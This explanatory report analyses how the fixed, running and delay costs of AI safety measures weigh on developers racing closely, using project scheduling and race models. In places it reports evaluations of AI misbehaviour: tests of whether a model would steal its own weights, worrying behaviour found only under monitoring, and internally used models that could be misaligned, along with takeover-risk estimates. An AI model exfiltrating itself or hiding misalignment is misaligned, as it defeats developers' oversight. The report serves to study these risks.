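# Delay Costs and Fixed Costs of AI Safety Measures in a Competitive Race

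## What safety measures cost and why developers race

AI safety measures are steps a developer takes to keep its AI systems from doing serious harm on their own or helping people do it. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse help with building a weapon. Others add checks around the model, such as a program that screens its answers. Others mostly involve waiting, such as testing for longer before release or starting the next model later. All of these measures have a cost, and the companies that bear it are competing to build the most capable system. How much a measure hurts a developer depends on the form of the cost and how close the nearest competitor is.

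### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and its developer builds it in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the developer feeds a very large neural network an enormous body of text and other data, for weeks or months on a large computing cluster, and adjusts the network until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to steer. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of the work of alignment, meaning getting a model to act as its developer intends, happens at this stage. Staff and sometimes outside testers then evaluate what the model can do (including dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks) and how it behaves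 when it works alone. After that the developer's employees use the model, and finally customers get it. In practice the stages overlap, since engineers may well try out an early version while tests are still running.

Internal use feeds the next model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code serves to build the successor. A hold-up before internal use therefore costs a developer twice, once in sales and once in slower research, while a hold-up between internal use and release costs sales but lets the research run on. (Either kind moves the finishing date only if it falls on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another.)

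### The safety tax and its three forms

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the second term in an August 2019 talk, where he described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

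That idea was fairly narrow. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the post that shared the talk, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that the scheme applied the tax only to alignment and left out the work of making systems competent. In the broad sense, the safety tax covers everything that safety requires of a developer, including testing, security and waiting. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises the two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to bear it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses reducing it by designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start and by finding ways to convert existing ones.

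A restaurant pays a similar tax in three forms. A fire door is a fixed cost because the owner buys it once, however many guests come. Checking the temperature of every dish is a running cost because it takes up kitchen time for as long as the restaurant is open. The owner bears a delay cost while the finished restaurant stays closed awaiting a health inspection and a rival across the street serves customers.

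Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made nearly the same distinctions for AI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. Its figures are dated, but they show the orders of magnitude. For fixed costs, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, had cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The money went on code, researchers, computing and the people who rated answers. Most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so a model ten times larger would have needed about the same effort.

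Leike proposed measuring the running cost of a safer model by how much extra computing it needs, each time it runs, to do a task as well as the unsafe one. This tax is expressed as a percentage of the computing the unsafe model uses. A model that must write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it must write four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.)

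The third form, calendar time, appears in the same essay. Aligning a pretrained model required a series of steps that had to be done in order: collecting prompts, collecting sample answers, training on those, collecting comparisons between answers, training a second model to predict people's preferences, reinforcement learning, and a final round of human evaluation. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse code and data. An earlier fixed cost had therefore reduced a later delay. Leike warned against counting on this to continue, since the old techniques stop working once models do things that people struggle to judge, and the new techniques also take time.

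An engineering cost can also become a delay cost. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to projects that include alignment. In the accounts, this is an engineering cost, and perhaps hardly a cost at all, because the company was already paying those salaries. But the company also gives up whatever those employees would have built. If their old teams now finish later, part of the engineering cost is a delay cost, which an estimate based only on payroll will miss.

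### How the tax changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as a quantity that varies with how capable a technology has become, rather than as a fixed percentage. The tax is all the safety work needed to keep the technology safe divided by all the work put into its capability so far, with both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months.

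Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on capability and needs $1 billion of safety work, a tax of 10%. If the safety problem has a clean solution, the same $1 billion still suffices when capability spending reaches $100 billion, and the tax falls to 1%. Cotton-Barratt calls such problems once-and-done and gives the example of fire-resistant materials, which still work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. If the danger instead grows in step with capability, the developer needs $10 billion of safety work by then, and the tax stays at 10% indefinitely. Computer security is like this because each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but always use up a little capacity, and individual holes in computer security often have clean fixes.

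Cotton-Barratt expects that the safety tax will most often rise to a peak and then decline as a technology matures. A weak technology needs little protection and a mature one needs only the upkeep of known methods, but in between, the developer must both apply safety methods and do the research to find them. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can jointly bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and what level the tax settles at. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never passes 0.1%, but it will be very hard if safety work has to exceed capability work a thousandfold for a while.

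For AI, Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the necessary safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent (somewhat better than people at research and strategy). Cotton-Barratt argues that systems about as smart as people have limited means of causing an existential catastrophe, and that most of the safety methods should exist by the time systems are much stronger. Unlike other technologies, AI can itself do research. The necessary tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research is more likely to be automated first, partly because its progress is easier to measure, but is not very confident in the overall picture.

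These curves leave out the order in which work must happen, which Cotton-Barratt lists as a possible extension. Some safety work may only make sense once a model of a certain capability exists, and some needs time for thought. A 10% tax measured in dollars could represent either a safety team working alongside everyone else or five weeks a year in which everyone else waits. Both would produce the same graph, but they may leave the developer in different positions relative to its rivals.

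### Why developers race

The most obvious reason developers race is money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critic's reply to Amodei, describes the industry as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Leike pointed out that even a developer without rivals has some reason to hurry, because each day of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the less safe model. If the developer has rivals, those customers may also go elsewhere and stay there. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* notes that after an embarrassing failure, the precautions that would have prevented it look cheap. Beforehand, the developer sees mainly a faster rival and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

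Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom that can make the risks of AI more acute, and called for slower progress in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A second motive for racing concerns who builds powerful AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it must not be authoritarian states. Amodei adds that a careful company has more influence over other companies' practices when it leads, through the staff and customers it attracts, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

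In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley illustrates this motive with hypothetical numbers. A developer might believe there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the technology quickly itself, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then raise the chance of disaster from about 20% to 40%, so it is a bad choice even for a developer that finds 20% appalling. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are unreliable because every developer can believe that it is the safest, and if they all do, they all race. Karpf is unwilling to leave such judgements to the industry, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

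### How close the race is

A developer's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. In a November essay quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei gave these figures to explain why he called Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model "very substantial".

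Public test scores suggest that the leading US companies are closer still. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap on the same index of 8 points, or about four months, between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run). At that rate, Google's three-point gap is worth about six weeks, or less if progress has sped up since. By this rough conversion, Google trails the top by about the length of Anthropic's postponement.

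The gap between closed and open-weight models matters because anyone can build on open-weight models, whatever the leading companies agree among themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, based on the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

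Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's own calculation, based on how long a task AI models can complete, gives about 4.4 months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka's figure of three months for a Chinese model is also shorter than Amodei's 6 to 12 months, though Amodei's figure is an upper limit that the lead rarely exceeds. Part of the difference may come from unreleased models, since Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer's research benefits from a model as soon as its staff can use it, so a lead counted from release dates may understate the lead that matters.

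With leads this short, many people in the field think delay constrains a developer far more than money does. They hold that a company can absorb a large fixed cost, or give up a share of its computing for years, and keep its place, but may lose the lead by waiting a few weeks. The claim is strongest in a scenario from *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), where the first system past some level of ability improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project whose system is twice as capable and costs half as much, but takes 100 days longer to build, then loses. But Kokotajlo's other scenarios go against the claim. If AI takes over the economy gradually, over decades, price and performance decide the outcome and the date of arrival hardly matters.

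In Leike's essay, how much a running cost matters depends on whether the AI is sold. AI that does safety research inside a company has no customers to lose, so even a steep running cost may be bearable. If the computing for that research would come to 1% of the cost of a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. Delay still matters there, because safety research that falls behind forces a slowdown. But for a model on sale, Leike thought a running cost of just 10% might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival.

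## How to sort a measure by the kind of cost it imposes

A single safety measure can require both money and time from a developer. For example, to screen a model's answers for dangerous content, engineers have to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe. If the classifier isn't ready, the launch has to wait. Once in use, the classifier takes computing power for every answer. Five questions help to separate these costs.

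1. Does any capability work wait for the measure? Capability work here means building a model, getting it into use and starting on the next one. If all of that goes ahead on the same dates as before, the measure has no delay cost, however many people work on it.
2. Does the measure end or recur? A postponement happens once, but a waiting period after every new model comes back with each one. Two weeks after each of three models in a year add up to six weeks, the announced minimum for Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run.
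3. Does its cost grow with use? Building the classifier is a fixed cost, about the same for a thousand users as for a billion, while operating it is a running cost.
4. Can more money or staff shorten it? If so, the developer can buy back some of the delay.
5. Does it hold up release, research or both?

A running cost can turn into a delay through the computing it uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that a developer that gives a larger share of its computing to safety must take it from customers or from research. Taking it from customers reduces revenue, and taking it from research delays the next model, even though nobody announces a pause. In the paper's scenario, total computing doubles every six months, so the amount used by a constant 5% share doubles too.

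In project management, "crashing" means spending more to finish a task sooner. *Chapter 8. Resource Management*, from a project management textbook, gives an example where extra resources for three tasks cut a job from 12 days to 8. Crashing also works for safety testing, up to a point. In February 2026, Anthropic waited 24 hours before allowing general use by its own staff of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to the model's system card (a published account of its abilities and risks), a team from several departments used the day to run about a dozen assessments in parallel. The assessments included replaying a week of real coding requests from employees and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

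The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but Anthropic later listed what it had missed. The short window had led the team to focus on the most blatant failures, and the team had not tested the model enough on long tasks. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only once employees were using the model under monitoring. More computing would have allowed more test runs, which help in finding rare behaviour. But only wide use exposes a model to the full variety of situations, and the review was meant to hold off wide use. Money and staff could shorten the review to a day, but the shorter review would miss some of what a longer one would have found.

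### The critical path and slack

Suppose a developer plans to do the five tasks below for a new model, one after another. The model comes out after 28 weeks.

| Task | Weeks | What it needs first | Can it leave the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 | Nothing else in the plan | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | The pretrained model | No |
| Danger tests | 3 | The trained model | Early rounds can, the final round cannot |
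| Safeguard building | 5 | A version of the model to try them on | Mostly |
| Release preparation | 2 | Little, until the last checks | Mostly |

Every task in this plan is on the critical path, so a week's delay to any of them delays the end date by a week. *The Critical Path Method*, a guide from GAO, the US government's audit office, uses the term total float, or slack, for how long a task can slip without moving the end date.

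Reinforcement learning cannot start without a pretrained model, so those two tasks stay where they are. Safeguard building is more flexible. Suppose the engineers can work with the pretrained model, which exists after week 12, and need to finish by the end of the danger tests in week 21. They have nine weeks for five weeks of work, so they have four weeks of slack, and the overlap brings the release forward to week 23. If they start four weeks late, nothing happens. If they start six weeks late, the release slips by two weeks. GAO calls tasks with very little slack near-critical, and advises managers to watch them as closely as the critical ones. (The plan also assumes that the danger tests turn up nothing new. If they reveal an ability that nobody had prepared for, some of the safeguard work has to come afterwards.)

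The final danger tests are harder to move earlier. Testers can examine saved copies of the model during training, but further training may change what the model can do, so they still have to test the version that people will use. There are also safety reasons to start early. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already do harm in training or in the company's own tests. Early tests cause no delay if training continues while the testers work on a copy, but if training stops until they report, the tests are back on the critical path, at an earlier point than before.

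Slack also makes it hard to say how much delay a single measure causes. Suppose the engineers use all four weeks of their slack and finish the safeguards in week 21, on the same day the danger tests end. Skipping only one of the two would not bring the release forward, because the other would still take until week 21. Skipping both would save three weeks, yet a manager could truthfully report that each measure on its own adds no delay. It is therefore safer to compare the whole schedule with and without a set of measures than to add up separate estimates.

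### Release and research run on separate clocks

The day a model starts helping to build its successor also matters in a race, and a schedule that ends with the release leaves it out. In the 28-week plan, the developer might let its researchers use the model as soon as the danger tests end, after week 21. The developer then loses revenue during the remaining seven weeks of safeguard building and release preparation, but little research time. If the researchers start using the model right after reinforcement learning, in week 18, even the danger tests barely delay their work.

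Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, one day later than they would have without the review. The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, 15 weeks later, on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Not all of that gap was a safety delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that frontier companies normally use their best models internally for weeks or months of testing and improvement before a release. To measure the safety delay, one would need to know when Anthropic would have launched without it.

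Delaying a release can slow research a little, since sales help pay for computing. But it can also protect a developer's lead, because rivals can use a public model to automate their own research or train their models on its answers. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model, but still argues against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its argument is that the AI doing a company's research shapes the goals of the next AI, so if the internal AI is misaligned or loyal to a small group, a check just before release comes too late. Delay also means that the public, the government and outside researchers see only older models and have less time to react.

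The main objection is that holding back a release protects against misuse, because a stranger who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs access to the model. AI Futures Notes accepts this for the near term but doubts that it holds over several years, because defenders also learn from public models and a sudden jump in what the public can use is itself dangerous. A release delay takes up little research time and helps most against misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company.

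Other measures mainly delay research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule does not stop Anthropic from releasing the model to customers during that time. A government order can delay both research and release. According to AI Futures Notes, US export controls on Claude Fable delayed its public use and possibly its internal use, but not its development.

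### Common errors in estimating delay

Safety work often looks slower than it is because people count staff hours as delay. If each of the dozen assessments in Anthropic's 24-hour review had occupied three people, the review would have used 36 working days of staff time, or more than seven weeks for one person. The model still reached employees only one day later. An estimate in person-weeks is a sign of this error, especially when its author cannot name a task that had to wait. Staff time is a fixed cost unless those people were also needed for work on the critical path.

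People also often mistake a pause's nominal delay (its announced length) for its effective delay (how much later a given capability arrives). The two differ partly because a developer's stock of computing keeps growing while it waits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a paused lab reaches each later level of capability with more computing than it would have had on the original date. The lab can then move faster and make up some of the lost time. How much it makes up depends on how fast computing grows and how well research can use it.

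A company can also reschedule work during a pause, so the effective delay may differ from the announced one. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's six-week postponement, Archimedes asked whether the company had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and compute on their later training anyway. If so, pretraining had some slack, and postponing it by six weeks delays the company by less than six weeks. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that somebody would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Neither had inside information. The effective delay could also be longer than six weeks, since the employees whom Anthropic moved to alignment and other projects may not be back at their old work in January. An estimate that repeats the announced number without saying which capability will arrive later probably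 doesn't account for these differences.

Engineering work is budgeted as a fixed cost, so it is easy to miss the delay it causes when it starts too late. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. Building classifiers is ordinary engineering and has weeks of slack in the 28-week plan, but in this case the slack had run out. An earlier start might not have prevented the pause, since Anthropic may have learned only late how good the classifiers had to be. The sign of this kind of delay is a finished model that can't be released until a safeguard is ready.

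Reports also confuse delays to research with delays to release. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model and to its use by employees. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, however, Amodei applies the six weeks to the pretraining of the next model. The same essay separately describes paused launches and a period when Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Treating all three delays as a six-week launch delay would misstate the lost revenue and leave out most of the lost research time.

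### When developers choose measures by their cost

Even a correct cost estimate predicts what a developer will do only if the developer chooses measures by cost. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when developers do this. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can then either find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or get the developer to give up more usefulness.

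The AI safety group Redwood Research offers several ways to define usefulness. One of them, effective serial speed, suits a race well. It is the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, as a share of the rate it would have if it ignored the risk from its own AI's actions. In the 28-week plan, a developer that skipped both the danger tests and the safeguards would release after 20 weeks. If release is the goal, a developer that does everything in sequence works at 20/28 of full speed, or about 71%. Taking the safeguard work off the critical path raises this to 20/23, or about 87%. The metric also works for costs that don't involve waiting. Redwood Research's example is a safety measure that slows a developer as much as a 20% slowdown of all its computing and staff would.

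The tradeoff model fits what Redwood Research calls a rushed reasonable developer, one that takes the risks as seriously as people urging caution but cannot stop, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Such a developer will look for measures that provide the most safety for the delay they cause. The model can also fit a developer that cares much less, if people who do care have leverage over it. For instance, if valuable employees can credibly threaten to quit, the company may accept changes up to a certain total cost and let those employees choose them. The employees will choose the changes that provide the most safety within that limit.

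This way of sorting measures fits badly when the pressure for safety comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the company's. A company that wants to calm its critics will choose the measures that do so with the least expense and delay, and these may not be the ones that reduce risk most efficiently. A law may require a particular precaution, which its drafters had to choose in advance, partly for how easily an inspector can check it. In principle, a legal limit on total risk would avoid this problem by letting each company choose the most efficient way to meet it. Redwood Research doubts that such a limit will work. It expects companies to run yearly risks of an AI takeover of 10% or 20%, which regulators would find insane if they believed the figures, so any risk assessment that passes is likely to be wrong. It thinks that pressure will come from both inside and outside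 companies, and that outside pressure is plausibly more important.

When a developer adopts a measure under outside pressure, its decision is weak evidence that the measure imposed only a small burden. Outsiders can easily understand a postponement with a date attached but find it hard to judge a better classifier, so pressure may favour delay even where engineering would bring more safety with less burden. A developer may also want the visibility. In Johnson's reading, Anthropic meant its postponement partly to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt. If so, the company was also seeking influence over its rivals, and comparing the six weeks only with the added safety of one model omits that benefit.

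## Why delay weighs more than money when rivals are close

Suppose two developers race for a prize worth V dollars, and one of them has a lead of L months. Luck also plays a part, so a lead makes winning likelier without guaranteeing it. A convenient formula for the leader's chance of winning is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kL))

The number k measures how much each month of lead matters. At a tie, L is zero and the chance is 50%. If k is 0.5 per month, a one-month lead raises the chance to 62%, and a six-month lead raises it to 95%.

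A safety measure that delays the developer by d months shortens its lead from L to L − d. If d is short, the expected loss is roughly the prize times the slope of the curve times the delay:

delay cost ≈ V × k × p(1 − p) × d

The fixed cost F is the same whatever the lead, but the delay cost changes with the lead because of the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at a tie and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The table below uses invented values, a prize of $100 billion and k = 0.5 per month, so only the pattern matters.

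| Lead | Chance of winning | Cost of a one-month delay | Delay that costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $12.5 billion | 2.4 days |
| 3 months | 82% | $7.5 billion | 4 days |
| 6 months | 95% | $2.3 billion | 12 days |

With these numbers, a developer in a tie should be willing to spend $1 billion on engineering to avoid a delay of two and a half days. With a six-month lead, it should spend that much only to avoid a delay of nearly two weeks. Even in a tie, though, a safeguard that cost $20 billion would be worse for the developer than a one-month delay.

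The formula is only accurate for short delays. A developer with a six-month lead loses about $2.8 billion by waiting one month, and each further month costs more because the lead is shrinking. The sixth month costs $12.2 billion, and all six cost about $45 billion, more than three times the total at a constant $2.3 billion a month.

The result also depends heavily on k. If k is 0.1 a month, a month's delay costs $2.5 billion at a tie and $2.3 billion with a six-month lead, so closeness hardly matters. If k is 2, the delay costs $50 billion at a tie and about $1 million with a six-month lead. Anyone who says that a close race makes delay unaffordable is therefore assuming that a small lead largely determines who wins.

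### A race in which safety costs only speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

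A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the second by D. If the leader chooses safety level S, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below S − D. Winning that way is worth S − D to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth S(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, because the leader succeeds with probability S. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two values are equal, at S = D/e. The leader therefore sets its safety to D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

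At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6. At an exact tie, the winner takes no precautions if enmity is above zero.

More teams make a close second more likely. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. When two teams at maximum enmity have capabilities that vary between 0 and 2, and neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. Public test scores bring AI developers closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities, although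 the scores don't cover unreleased models.

The model explains why a short lead leaves little room for a safety measure that slows the leader down. It leaves out money, so it cannot show that money matters less than delay. But if we added a fixed sum that every team had to pay at the start, the second team's payoff would fall by the same amount whether or not it overtook the leader, so the leader's safety level would still be D/e.

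### A race with a money cost and a speed cost

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which safety measures cost money and slow development. Two developers must each complete W steps. A safe developer pays a cost c every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but runs a risk r of a setback that wipes out all its gains. The two share market revenue b each round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

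The payoffs are easiest to compare as averages per round. Leaving revenue and the cost c aside for the moment, they are:

- If both developers are safe, each gets B/2W.
- If both are unsafe, they finish s times sooner but may lose everything, so each gets (1 − r) × sB/2W.
- If only one is unsafe, it gets (1 − r) × sB/W and the safe one gets nothing.

Revenue and c add or subtract a few units per round. When B/W is much larger than b and c, those units make almost no difference, and c drops out. Both developers then do better in an all-safe race than in an all-unsafe one if B/2W is greater than (1 − r) × sB/2W. Cancelling B/2W from both sides leaves 1 > (1 − r)s, or

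r > 1 − 1/s.

This condition counts only the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster would also hurt the public, there is reason to adopt safety measures at lower levels of risk.

Whether developers will actually play safe is another matter. In the model they tend to copy whoever earns more, and over time this favours the risk-dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe play earns B/2W against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns the other two payoffs in the list. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant if

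B/2W > (1 − r) × (sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 50% faster (s = 1.5), an all-safe race is better for both developers once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but playing safe becomes risk-dominant only above 78%. Between those levels, both would gain if both played safe, but the model predicts that neither will. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and see a case for regulation there. They argue that below 33%, safety rules would only reduce the developers' welfare.

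The claim that c drops out can be checked against the example Han and colleagues use, where B is 10,000, W is 100, b is 4 and c is 1. In each round, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out an unsafe developer, which then earns no revenue for that round. Keeping every term in the formulas gives these thresholds:

| Change to the example | Risk above which all-safe is better for both | Risk above which safe play is risk-dominant |
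|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 77% |
| Money cost doubled, from 1 to 2 | 35% | 78% |
| Speed gain doubled, from 50% to 100% | 50% | 83% |

Doubling the money cost moves each threshold by about one percentage point. Doubling the speed gain moves them by about 16 and 6 points.

In the model, even a tiny delay from safety measures greatly raises the risk level at which safe play becomes risk-dominant. If unsafe developers are only 1% faster, an all-safe race is better for both at any risk above 1%, but safe play isn't risk-dominant until the risk reaches 67%, because a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize however small its lead. With no speed difference, the two would tie and split the prize, and both thresholds would be zero.

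This jump disappears if a slightly faster developer is only slightly more likely to win. When k is 0.5, the logistic curve gives a lone unsafe developer with a 12-day lead a 55% chance of winning. In units of the prize, safe play then earns 0.50 against a safe rival and 0.45 against an unsafe one, while unsafe play earns 0.55 and 0.50 respectively, each multiplied by (1 − r). Safe play is therefore risk-dominant at any risk above about 10%. The model supports the claim that speed outweighs money when the prize is large, but it greatly exaggerates how much a very short delay matters.

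More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the prize. With s at 1.5, the threshold for safe play rises from 78% with two developers to 88% with three and 94% with five, while the threshold for the better joint outcome stays at 33%. The calculation treats all developers as equally connected rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks in which a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became less common in these simulations at almost every combination of speed and risk.

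The money cost of safety matters more than the delay when the prize is so far away that revenue along the way matters more than the prize. Kokotajlo's scenario of a gradual takeover of the economy is close to this case. If unsafe developers are never found out, an all-safe race is then better for both developers when r exceeds 2c/b, which doesn't depend on s. With b at 4, doubling c from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 50% to 100%.

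### Up-front and continuing costs in patent races

Economists had earlier found that the form of a cost can change how firms respond to competition. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models identical firms racing to make an invention, with all the rewards going to the first to succeed. Each firm pays a lump sum for research upfront, and a larger sum makes an early success more likely. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the first success still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

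Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model in *Market Structure and Innovation* so that each firm pays a continuing research cost until one of them succeeds, in addition to any fixed cost of entry. With this change, firms spend at a higher rate when they have more rivals.

Suppose a firm and its only rival each have a 50% chance of winning, and the race lasts a year on average. Two more equal rivals cut the firm's chance to 25% and the expected length of the race to six months. If the firm paid $1 billion up front, it still bears the full amount for half the chance of winning. If it instead pays $1 billion a year until the race ends, its expected spending also halves, to $500 million. More rivals also make a slow firm more likely to lose, which gives the firm a reason to spend faster. The entry cost in Lee and Wilde's model does not affect this decision, because it reduces profit by the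 same amount at any rate of spending. It matters only if it is high enough to keep the firm out of the race.

Loury's lump sum resembles a fixed cost of safety, and the continuing payments resemble a running cost. But both are money firms spend to go faster, while a delay is time in which a developer makes no progress. Neither model includes safety, so the opposite responses to competition do not directly show whether a developer would rather pay for a safeguard or wait for one.

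The models also don't let a firm build a lead. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains that in races of this type, a firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on its current research, not on its past spending. The models can still be used to estimate what a pause costs. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and each of two firms succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a month. If one firm pauses, its rival may finish first, and the paused firm would lose its 50% chance of the prize. A short pause therefore costs $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.25, or $12.5 billion a month. A second rival lowers the firm's chance to one in three but doubles the rivals' combined rate to 0.5, so the cost rises to about $16.7 billion a month. More competition thus raises the cost of waiting in these models, as it does in those of Armstrong and Han.

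Later patent-race models let one firm lead. Gilbert reports that in some of these models, firms compete hardest when their knowledge is about equal, and a firm that falls too far behind gives up. The leader then only has to stay in front. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start can keep a rival out, but competition becomes vigorous if the follower has a chance to leap ahead.

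These results agree with the logistic formula that a delay does little harm to a developer's position when its lead is long, but Gilbert also describes contrary simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski, in which a leader may rely on what it already knows while the follower works harder to catch up. A developer that measures its lead today and assumes its rivals will keep their present pace could therefore underestimate how much a delay will hurt its position.

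### An experiment with paired participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified version of Han's race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

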